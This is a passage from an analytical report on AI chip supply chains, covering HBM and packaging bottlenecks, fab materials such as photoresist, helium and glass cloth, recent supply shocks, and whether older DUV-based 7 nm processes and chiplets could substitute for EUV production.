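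Fear of a glut is still a good reason for caution. Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that by July 2026 investors were already worried that supply could exceed demand by 2028. SK hynix's shares lost about half their value between mid-2026 and late October, despite its record profits. AGI might remove much of this fear, but it couldn't recover the years lost while companies held off building.

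Until the new fabs open, memory makers have to find space in old ones. Patel says Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, and Micron says the industry is converting cleanrooms from flash storage to DRAM. Consumers are also getting less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's consumer unit was its only unit to ship less in a recent quarter, yet the unit's margin was 88%.

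Patel thinks yearly phone sales could fall from 1.1 billion to 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly through the loss of cheaper models. If the 500 million missing phones would have had 6 GB of memory each, the wafers for that memory could instead provide HBM for about 3 million B300s, a large but one-time gain.

### How fast packaging grew

Packaging is a good test of how quickly the industry can remove a bottleneck when customers will pay for it. CoWoS capacity was already short in 2023. These are estimates of how many interposer wafers TSMC could process:

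| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth in a year, from midpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| End of 2026, projected | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027, reported plan | At least 200,000 | At least 1.5-fold |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI's compilation. The 2026 projection is from the research firm TrendForce, cited in techsoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in Chen's (2026) *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but it forecasts average growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to The Standard. That would multiply packaging capacity by about 19 in five years. TSMC's wafer capacity would only double in five years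 at the 15% annual growth Dean estimates.

Patel describes CoWoS as a much simpler process than making chips. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than in a processor, so a packaging plant can use older lithography machines and doesn't need EUV. Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, compared with 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Outside packaging companies can also take on some of the work.

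Yield also seems to be less of a problem for packaging than for chipmaking. TSMC's largest packages in mass production have a yield of 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, compared with the roughly 45% that the simple defect formula gave for an H100-sized chip on a good new process.

CoWoS also grew quickly because it started small. At the end of 2023, TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that the world made roughly 280,000 advanced processor wafers a month for the chips of 2025. If CoWoS reaches 200,000 a month, it will no longer be growing from a small base.

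Packaging is still a constraint, though probably no longer the tightest. Epoch AI found that it was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 and then eased. But Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year.

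Packaging grew extremely fast by the standards of chip manufacturing, but this didn't end the shortage because demand grew about as fast. TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year, which is almost the same as its growth rate for CoWoS.

### How the bottleneck moves

As packaging eased in 2025, HBM became the main limit. American companies were buying processors with more memory, and their demand more than made up for the sales in China that export controls had cut off. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. It expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and advanced processors to become harder to get as more AI chips move to 3 nm. Patel expects the supply of EUV machines to be the main limit from 2028 or 2029.

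If every finished chip needs fixed amounts of each part, then

output = the smallest of P/p, M/m and K/k

P, M and K are the supplies of processor wafers, memory wafers and packaging capacity, and p, m and k are the amounts of each needed per chip. Increasing any supply other than the one that is scarcest relative to those amounts does not increase output.

Suppose packaging capacity starts at 20 gigawatts a year and grows 80% a year, memory starts at 25 and grows 50%, and processors start at 80 and grow 25%. The starting points and the rates for memory and processors are invented, but the order roughly follows what has happened so far.

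| Year | Packaging (GW) | Memory (GW) | Processors (GW) | Output (GW) | Yearly growth since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 80 | 20 | |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 125 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 210 | 127 | 195 | 127 | 50% |
| 6 | 680 | 285 | 305 | 285 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,204 | 641 | 477 | 477 | 29% |

Output grows quickly at first because AI uses only a small share of the available processors. Growth then slows towards the rate of the slowest-growing part, and by year eight most packaging capacity is idle. In practice nobody would build that much unused capacity, so packaging capacity would grow more slowly too.

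The growth of CoWoS packaging shows that human builders can roughly double one part of the chip supply chain each year for three years when the machines are fairly simple. It is weaker evidence that the whole industry could double every year after AGI, because packaging was one of the easiest parts to expand, and the hardest parts to expand will tend to limit growth for longest.

The proportions aren't completely fixed, which makes the limit less strict. Designers can give a processor less memory, and software developers can shrink the caches. These changes help most when only one part is scarce. If HBM, 3 nm wafers and packaging are all short, as they were in September 2026, trading one for another helps less.

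An automated economy could also address the bottlenecks all at once. They appeared in sequence partly because companies waited for prices to rise before building. If memory makers had started new fabs in 2024, when Patel says the need was already clear, many of those fabs would be opening in 2026. AI planners with reliable orders could expand all the parts together, so the total delay would be closer to the longest lead time than to the sum of the lead times.

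Automated construction might help expand memory production at first. Patel says the biggest obstacle in 2026 and 2027 is that memory makers have nowhere to put new machines. Robots could help to build the cleanrooms. Memory also depends less on EUV, which makes up about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer but only a percentage in the teens for a DRAM wafer. A future design called 3D DRAM would stack the memory cells inside each chip and get many more bits from each EUV exposure. Patel expects it around the end of the decade or early in the next. Switching to it would require a very different mix of machines, easing demand for EUV machines but increasing demand for equipment that deposits and etches films.

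## Chemicals, gases and materials

Machines and cleanrooms last for years, but a fab uses up chemicals, gases and wafers every day. Some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to an OECD count cited by Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. If one of them runs out, production can stop. Doubling the world's fabs every year would require the suppliers of all these materials to double their output every year too.

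### What a fab uses up

Wafer makers melt very pure silicon in a quartz crucible, pull a single crystal from the melt, then slice it into wafers and polish them. Fabs also use quartz for furnace tubes and wafer holders because it withstands heat and sheds few impurities.

In the fab, machines build up films on the wafer from specialised gases and liquids and coat them with photoresist. Hydrofluoric acid etches silicon oxide and cleans the wafer, and other acids and solvents remove residues. Between layers, polishing machines flatten the surface with a slurry of fine abrasive particles in liquid. Helium carries heat away from the wafer during etching. The lasers in DUV machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon.

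Packaging needs its own materials. The processors and memory sit above a substrate, a small board that connects them to the main circuit board. Its core is resin reinforced with woven glass cloth, and the layers above the core contain an insulating film that comes almost entirely from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Ordinary glass expands more than silicon when heated, which can warp a large package, so AI chips use a low-expansion type called T-glass.

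Materials for chipmaking have to be extremely pure. Brewer Science, which makes coatings for wafers, looks for flaws as small as 20 nm and is trying to get impurities below one part per trillion, according to its *5 Reasons Why Defect Reduction is Critical in Semiconductor Material Success*. One part per trillion is a gram in a million tonnes. A millilitre of acid with that concentration of iron still contains about 10 billion iron atoms.

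Chip factories can need small quantities of some materials. By Patel's figures, the chips for a gigawatt of Rubin systems need about 2 million EUV exposures. If each exposure takes 2 millilitres of photoresist, the total is 4,000 litres. Expanding photoresist production tenfold wouldn't require an enormous plant, but every batch would have to match the purity and consistency of earlier ones.

### Suppliers and new plants

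These are rough figures for five important materials. The qualification times are the least certain, because chipmakers rarely publish them.

| Material | Suppliers | Where production is | Time to build a plant | Time to qualify a new source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV photoresist | Four companies make most of it | Mainly Japan | About 2 years | 1 to 2.5 years |
| 300 mm silicon wafers | Five companies make most of them | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany, Singapore, US | 2.5 to 3 years | About a year |
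| Chemicals for thin films | Several, but often one or two for a particular chemical | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, US, Europe | About 3 years | About a year |
| Helium | A few gas companies | Mainly the US and Qatar | Several years | Weeks to months |
| T-glass cloth | One at the highest grade | Japan and Taiwan | About 2 years | About a year |

The wafer figure fits GlobalWafers' plant in Texas, which broke ground in December 2022 and opened in May 2025. The figure for thin-film chemicals comes from the German company Merck's plant in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Merck announced the €500 million investment in December 2021 (AmCham Taiwan, *Members in the News*, 2022) and broke ground on the main site in February 2023 (AmCham Taiwan, *Chemicals’ Vital Role in the Semiconductor Ecosystem*, 2025). The site didn't open until December 2025 (*Merck Inaugurates Semiconductor Solutions Site in Taiwan to Support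 AI Growth*, 2025), so a chemical plant can take longer to build than a fab.

A chemical plant also costs much less than a fab. Deloitte puts the price of a fairly small leading-edge fab at $10 billion to $12 billion, about 20 times that of Merck's plant. Chipmakers or AI companies could afford to pay for chemical plants before they needed them. Suppliers have less reason to take that risk. In 2024, the head of Merck's specialty gases division told reporters that Taiwanese firms would need large quantities of certain chemicals in perhaps five or seven years, and suggested that Merck would decide what to build closer to that time (Taipei Times (2024)).

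### How a fab qualifies a new source

A chemical that meets its written specification can still ruin wafers. Contamination can come from the material, its container or the equipment that delivers it, and inadequate testing can cost a fab millions of dollars in lost wafers, according to SEMI's *Material Qualification for Yield Improvement and Cost Saving*. Every process change therefore has to pass tests based on industry standards and the company's own requirements (Nair and Chin, 2019, *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication*).

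Even a university cleanroom is careful about this. Under Washington Nanofabrication Facility's *New Process Request Approval Flow* (2020), a staff member assesses how a new material might affect other people's work and helps write a test plan, which other staff and users then review. A chipmaker has far more to lose. For a new photoresist at a 2 nm fab, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | What the fab does | Rough time |
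| --- | --- | --- |
| Review | Checks the ingredients, the supplier's plant and the risk to other steps | 1 month |
| Short tests | Coats blank wafers, counts defects and prints test patterns | 1 to 2 months |
| Full run | Processes wafers with the old and new resist side by side | 4 months |
| Reliability tests | Runs finished chips at high temperature and voltage, often for 1,000 hours | 6 weeks |
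| Limited production | Uses several batches of the resist on one line to check that they match | 4 months |

That comes to about a year if nothing goes wrong. If the resist fails the full run, the supplier changes the recipe and the fab loses another four months.

AI could shorten the review and choose recipes that are more likely to pass. It would affect the full runs much less unless the fab also cut its cycle time. At the 50-day cycle that Rapidus promises, the same sequence would take about seven months. Fabs can also test several suppliers at once, so qualification delays new sources but does not strictly limit how many a fab can add each year.

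A new fab can avoid some of the delay by using materials from plants that its owner has already approved. AmCham Taiwan expects TSMC's overseas fabs to start with chemicals shipped from Taiwan, because changing suppliers could reduce their yield. This works as long as the existing plants have spare output. If the number of fabs doubled every year, suppliers would soon have to build new plants and chipmakers would have to approve them, although a close copy of an existing plant should be easier to approve than a new supplier's product.

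### Supply shocks since 2019

In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, some photoresists (including those for EUV) and a polymer for displays. A licence could take up to 90 days. According to Envisioning, Japanese companies such as Stella Chemifa and Morita were the leading makers of high-purity hydrofluoric acid. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell almost to zero in August, but it started approving shipments again that month, so the worst of the disruption was brief.

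South Korean companies looked for other sources anyway. Soulbrain, a domestic chemical maker, had expanded its production of high-purity acid by January 2020. EUV photoresist was much harder to replace. Samsung reportedly bought some from a plant in Belgium, but a resist from a South Korean company, Dongjin Semichem, didn't pass Samsung's tests until late 2021. The dispute didn't cause any reported fall in chip output. It suggests that a fab can replace a relatively simple chemical in about half a year, while a new supplier of the most difficult ones may need more than two years.

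Neon became scarce when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both had stopped production by March. Prices rose several-fold. Chipmakers used their stocks of neon, bought more from China and recycled more of it. By October, SK hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers. Chip production fell later that year because of weak demand, not a lack of neon.

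Natural deposits are harder to replace than factories. Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supplies most of the quartz for the crucibles in which silicon crystals are grown. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, and both mining companies there stopped work. One of them, Sibelco, was producing and shipping again about two weeks later. No chipmaker reported lost output, but crucible and wafer makers had enough stock to easily cover such a short gap, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the industry could manage a year without the mines.

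### The helium shortage of 2026

The helium shortage has lasted much longer. Iranian strikes in early March shut most of Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and removed an estimated 27–30% of world supply, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026). Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports. The loss affected South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips. South Korea had relied on Qatar for about 65% of its helium imports (Fortune, 2026), and Taiwan had relied on it for nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026).

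Chip output seems to have held up despite the helium shortage. *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production ten weeks after the shortage began. GlobalFoundries, a maker of older chips, expected the shortage to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter. About 30% of world supply was still missing in November, but a chemist interviewed in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) hadn't heard of any companies closing plants.

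Stocks alone can't explain this. A helium consultant cited by Tom's Hardware said chipmakers could store about six weeks' worth, and The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* put South Korean stocks at up to six months. The shortage had outlasted both by November, so chipmakers must have relied heavily on other suppliers and on recycling. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses.

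Chipmakers could switch suppliers partly because helium from Texas is the same substance as helium from Qatar. A fab still has to check the purity of the new supply, but it doesn't have to adjust a recipe as it would for a new photoresist. Chipmakers could also outbid other users for the gas that remained. Both advantages depend on other suppliers having helium to sell, and governments have started to protect their own supplies. Russia imposed export controls in April (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned exports in July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

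### A shortage caused by growth

The other shocks showed how well chipmakers cope when they lose a supplier. The T-glass shortage is a better guide to growth after AGI because demand grew faster than supply, without any loss of production.

Only Nittobo, a Japanese company, can make the highest grade of glass cloth in large quantities with the necessary quality certification, according to CENS. Prices have risen 20–30%, and lead times for glass-cloth laminates have grown from 8–10 weeks to more than 20, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have booked most of this year's premium cloth, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026). Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to ask for more. As with memory, the shortage probably hurts phone makers more than AI companies.

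Nittobo plans to triple its capacity between the fiscal years ending in March 2026 and March 2029, but its president says "even this expansion will not be enough". Tripling in three years is growth of 44% a year. If chip efficiency improves 35% a year, as Dean assumes, and each unit of chip area needs the same amount of glass, computing power could grow 1.95-fold a year. So a single supplier with human builders is planning almost enough growth for computing power to double every year. However, larger packages may need more glass per unit of chip area, and phones also use some of the cloth.

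The expansion is also cheap by the AI industry's standards. Nittobo has committed about $550 million to semiconductor materials, less than a thousandth of the industry's yearly capital spending on AI. The Taiwanese company Nan Ya will also weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Expands Glass-Fiber Output with Nan Ya* (2025). Customers could presumably have prevented much of the shortage by paying for new furnaces two years earlier.

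### Which materials could limit yearly doubling

Plant construction is the main limit on the supply of silicon wafers, neon, common acids and glass cloth. Binder found that mining slows an automated economy only slightly, and most of these materials come from abundant elements (neon, for example, comes from the air).

AI companies could expand for some time before they ran short of wafers. By Patel's figures, the 20 gigawatts that American data centres are adding in 2026 need about 4.6 million wafers. The world's fabs can process about 110 million 300 mm wafers a year, so that use could double four times before it exceeded two-thirds of present capacity. AI would have to take those wafers from phones, cars and everything else, but if its use doubled every year, wafer makers would have four years to build new plants, which takes about three.

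Automated construction would help most with these materials. Robots could build many chemical plants at once, and the plants need few people to run them. Merck's Kaohsiung site created only 150 jobs. Materials suppliers have had little reason to prepare for rapid growth. According to I-Connect007's *SEMI, Linx Consulting Unveil Wafer Fab Materials Quarterly Report*, photoresist sales fell 11% in 2023 and rose 14% in 2024, which left them barely higher than in 2022.

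Qualification matters more for EUV photoresist, the newest thin-film chemicals and new kinds of glass cloth. It could easily delay the first surge of growth after AGI by a year or two. After that, companies could keep growing by copying approved plants, provided they started building and testing each round of plants before they needed the output.

Helium is the clearest case of a natural limit. Producers get it mainly as a by-product of natural gas, so they can't increase output much without suitable gas fields and new separation plants. Qatar's next plant was due in 2027, but it is at Ras Laffan, so the war may delay it. Russia's Amur plant opened in 2021 and was designed to supply about 30% of world demand, but in 2025 Russia supplied only 9% of the world's helium.

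The world produces roughly 180 million cubic metres of helium each year. If chipmaking used a fifth of that and its use doubled annually, it would need all of today's output in a little over two years. The US Geological Survey estimates that about 40 billion cubic metres are recoverable worldwide, according to Fortune. If chipmaking's use kept doubling, it would consume all of that in about ten years.

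Recycling could delay this considerably:

| Share of helium recovered | Purchases compared with no recycling | Years of doubling gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | One-fifth | 2.3 |
| 90% | One-tenth | 3.3 |
| 95% | One-twentieth | 4.3 |
| 99% | One-hundredth | 6.6 |

Fabs that already recycle helium would gain less. Going from 85% to 95% recovery, for example, would give TSMC about another year and a half. Engineers could also redesign machines to use less helium, and if the need were urgent, producers could extract more from gas they now burn without separating the helium out. Helium supply probably wouldn't stop computing power from doubling for the first few years after AGI, but it could become a serious problem over a decade.

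When demand doubles every year, a stockpile that would last six months at this year's rate lasts only three months at next year's. Stockpiles would be most useful for covering shortfalls until new plants open. Neon and silicon wafers keep well, but photoresist usually expires within a year, so its makers have to expand production almost in step with the fabs.

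## Using older processes and chiplets instead

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chips in 2028 or 2029. Chipmakers could avoid that limit by going back to processes that don't need EUV. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, on a 7 nm process that printed every layer with DUV light.

DUV machines are also easier to get. ASML plans to make about 130 immersion machines, its most advanced DUV type, in 2026, twice its EUV output. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Fabs that make phone, car and memory chips already own many more of them. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), even the older NXT:1980, which export rules still allowed into China in 2025, can make 7 nm chips, and probably finer ones if the owner accepts low throughput and yield.

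A society short of EUV could use these machines for AI chips, join many chiplets (small chips) in each package, and pay for the extra electricity. If each copy of an AGI could do a professional's job, the higher running costs probably wouldn't deter many buyers.

### How repeated exposures imitate finer printing

Chipmakers describe fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. A DUV machine that prints 38 nm features has a minimum pitch of about 76 nm in a single exposure.

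The simplest way to halve the pitch is to use two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, then prints and etches the lines between them. If the second exposure is slightly out of place, some gaps end up too narrow and others too wide.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem. The fab prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and etches the lines away, leaving two thin walls for each line. The walls serve as the stencil for the layer below. Doing this twice gives four walls per printed line.

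SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, relies on these methods because export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor from N+3, SMIC's newest 7 nm process, and measured its layers:

| Method | Smallest pitch in principle | What N+3 appears to use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
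| One exposure | 76 nm | Middle wiring layers, at 80–82 nm |
| Double patterning | 38 nm | Second and third wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm |
| Quadruple patterning | 19 nm | Lowest wiring layer and transistor fins, at about 32 nm |

N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses some EUV. TSMC's N3P, the 3 nm process used for Nvidia's Rubin, fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

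Repeated patterning adds many lithography steps. Before 7 nm production began, ASML estimated that the process would take 34 lithography steps with immersion machines or nine with EUV, Semiconductor Engineering reported. ASML was trying to sell EUV machines, but TSMC later had a similar result. On its 5 nm process, each EUV layer replaced more than three immersion layers, according to the industry website SemiWiki.

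The extra steps also lengthen the cycle time. Fabs average 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so 25 more steps would add roughly four or five weeks. TSMC reported a shorter cycle and better yield when it replaced some immersion layers with EUV in its 6 nm process.

The financial cost is less clear. Another SemiWiki article argues that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. It estimates that even four DUV exposures use slightly less energy.

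Yield depends on how precisely the fab controls each step. With quadruple patterning, neighbouring lines come from different stages of the process, so their widths can differ. N+3's narrowest wires vary between 21.5 and 24 nm. The method also produces only parallel lines, which the fab has to cut with further masks, so designers have less freedom in chip layout.

A 7 nm process can still achieve good yield despite these problems. TSMC's original 7 nm process used only DUV and reached 0.09 defects per cm², about as good as its 5 nm process with EUV. Going much finer would be harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm, but would probably need quadruple patterning on more layers.

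### How much slower is an older chip?

In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested this route to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. He noted that the A100 does 312 teraflops of 16-bit arithmetic and the B100, a Blackwell chip, a little over 1,000. The gain is only about threefold, and part of it comes from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. He supposed that the world could make 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, each with about half the computing power of a 3 nm wafer, and thought this might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts of computing capacity.

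Dylan Patel objected that Nvidia optimised the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic but cares mostly about 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic for Rubin. He also put Blackwell's 16-bit performance at 1,000 to 2,000 teraflops. The upper figure would be a sixfold gain over the A100. But Blackwell has two processor dies and the A100 has one, so the gain per die is between 1.6-fold and 3.2-fold.

His main objection was about moving data. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Large models already run on many chips (DeepSeek used 160 for its public service). If each chip does less, the model has to spread across more of them, and more of its data has to cross the slow links, which also uses power.

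As evidence, he compared Blackwell with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Blackwell performs about 20 times as well when running DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second, although it is only two or three times as fast at arithmetic.

Blackwell's improvements over Hopper show how much design and networking matter, but they provide little evidence about the effect of finer printing, because both chips use the same generation of TSMC's process. A new 7 nm chip could copy some of these improvements. Dylan Patel agrees, though he thinks some of what Nvidia is doing with Rubin at 3 nm would be impossible at 7 nm.

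He also notes that any packaging improvement at 7 nm would probably work at 3 nm too, which is a good reason to prefer 3 nm when a company can get it. But if every EUV machine is already busy, an extra 7 nm chip can be worth making even if it is worse than a 3 nm chip. He accepts that companies might eventually want computing power badly enough to make these extra chips, although he thinks it unlikely.

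### Why small chips waste less silicon

The simple yield formula, exp(−A·D), shows how much silicon small chips can save. Epoch AI gives an example based on a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of these chips work, SMIC's process has about 0.26 defects per cm². The table applies that figure to different ways of getting 8 cm² of working silicon, about the area of an H100:

| Chips needed | Area of each (cm²) | Yield of each | Silicon used (cm²) |
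| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 12% | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 35% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 59% | 13 |
| 8 | 1 | 77% | 10 |

Making eight working small chips takes less than a sixth as much silicon as making one working large chip. The saving comes entirely from testing the small chips and discarding the bad ones before joining the rest. If a fab joined eight untested chips, the chance that all eight worked would be 0.77⁸, or 12%, the same as for the single large chip.

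Joining the chips also causes losses. If each chip has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, the chance that all of them survive is 92% for a package of eight and 78% for a package of 25. A failure wastes every good chip and memory stack in the package. The links between chips take up space and power, and even within a Blackwell package, data moves more slowly between the two dies than inside either one.

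Large packages are also hard to cool and to supply with data. Tesla's Dojo put 25 chips in a package the size of a wafer, but had no room for HBM. Dylan Patel thinks it is still probably the best chip for convolutional neural networks, an older kind of AI model used mainly on images, but not great for transformers, the kind behind today's language models.

### What China has achieved without EUV

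China is already trying this approach on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Together, the 2026 chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year.

Huawei has shrunk the dies in its chips to improve yield. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each, and SMIC makes far more of them. At 0.26 defects per cm², the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

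The public yield figures are close to the lower of these. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites the think tank CSIS's figure of 20% for SMIC's 7 nm process. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the AI dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese company, miss their specification.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data-centre AI chips, because such large dies would have low yields. But Huawei already uses N+3 for the 950, according to Epoch AI. TechInsights may still be right about very large dies. Another TechInsights analysis, *The $100 Billion Question*, argues that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give China reasonable yields and large volumes.

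The Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. At 4-bit precision, it reaches 2 petaflops, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. Only part of this 6.75-fold gap comes from the older process. The B300 has about twice as much processor silicon, and TSMC's process is perhaps 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's. The remaining factor of nearly three comes from chip design, clock speed and power, although a better process also helps with the last two.

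The clearest power figures come from phones. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest core in Huawei's processor draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on one watt. This makes Apple's core more than five times as efficient, but part of the difference comes from its better design rather than the manufacturing process.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips across 16 racks at about 0.4 terabytes a second each, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell rack links 72 chips at 0.9. An 8,192-chip system is due in late 2026, but it can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other. Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

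Memory limits Huawei's output more than wafers do. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would soon have enough capacity, but that without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. Huawei is likely to exceed that by giving half of its chips slower memory, probably of a kind used in phones. Another 430,000 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

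It is hard to tell how many advanced wafers China makes. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that put the whole country's output below 20,000. According to the report, China wants to reach 100,000 within one or two years, and some sources say it hopes to add another 500,000 by 2030. To go from 20,000 to 600,000 in just under five years, output would have to double every year.

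There are reasons to doubt those targets. Chinese chip executives say the industry is short of equipment and skilled staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*. Hua Hong, the second Chinese company to reach 7 nm, expects to make only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

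Older processes could probably do more after AGI than China's results suggest, because SMIC can't freely buy the best chipmaking equipment and Huawei can't legally buy the best HBM. A society with access to TSMC's 7 nm lines and SK hynix's memory would start from a much better position.

### How many 7 nm wafers replace one 3 nm wafer

TSMC's comparisons of its own processes give a rough answer. Suppose a company makes the same design at 7 nm and 3 nm, with the same clock speed and yield.

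TSMC says its 5 nm process fits 1.84 times as much logic per unit area as its 7 nm process and uses 30% less power at the same speed. It says N3E, a 3 nm process, fits 1.6 times as much logic as 5 nm, which makes the total gain over 7 nm 2.9-fold. But on-chip memory and analogue circuits shrink less than logic. For a chip that is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue, density rises about 1.5-fold from 7 nm to 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* gives a 1.3-fold gain from 5 nm to 3 nm, along with a 34% cut in power. One 3 nm wafer therefore replaces between 2.0 and 2.9 wafers at 7 nm.

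Together, the power savings cut electricity use to 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.46 of the 7 nm level, so the 7 nm version uses about 2.2 times as much. It also needs more chips, and so more links between them. The table's last three rows are based on a guess that this extra traffic reduces performance by 20%.

| Older process | Type of chip | Loss from joining | Wafers per 3 nm wafer | Electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
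| 7 nm | Mixed | None | 2.0 | 2.2 times |
| 7 nm | Nearly all logic | None | 2.9 | 2.2 times |
| 7 nm | Mixed | 20% | 2.5 | 2.7 times |
| 7 nm | Nearly all logic | 20% | 3.7 | 2.7 times |
| 16 nm | Nearly all logic | 20% | 11 | 6 times |

About three wafers and 2.7 times the electricity is a reasonable central estimate for 7 nm. The loss from joining chips could be much larger for a model that constantly moves data between them. A company could save electricity by running the chips more slowly, but it would then need more of them. The 16 nm row shows why most mature fabs would be of little use for AI processors without new equipment.

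If three 7 nm wafers replace one 3 nm wafer, matching a gigawatt of Rubin systems would take about 165,000 wafers instead of 55,000. At Dwarkesh Patel's figure of 150,000 wafers a month, a year's production would match about 11 gigawatts of Rubin systems, a bit more than half of what American data centres are adding in 2026. The 7 nm systems would draw up to 29 gigawatts. Reaching his figure of 50 or 100 gigawatts would therefore take several years of production, even if the total is measured by the 7 nm systems' own higher power use.

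### Memory, power and DUV machines

Making processors on older processes wouldn't reduce the need for high-bandwidth memory. Matching a gigawatt of Rubin chips would still take about 170,000 memory wafers, and Epoch AI expects memory to remain the main bottleneck through 2027. Until then, converted 7 nm lines might mostly make processors with no memory to go with them.

Memory makers also use EUV. In Patel's estimate for Rubin, the 3 nm processors account for just over half of the EUV exposures, so moving them to 7 nm could let the same EUV machines support about 2.2 times as much computing power. Further growth would require more EUV machines or memory made without them.

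CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already makes HBM without EUV, although Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will raise its output from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Output would grow about 2.7-fold a year, but from a very small base.

If the same computing power took three times as much processor silicon, packaging plants would have to handle up to three times as much area. They could probably catch up in about two years if their capacity kept growing as fast as CoWoS capacity has.

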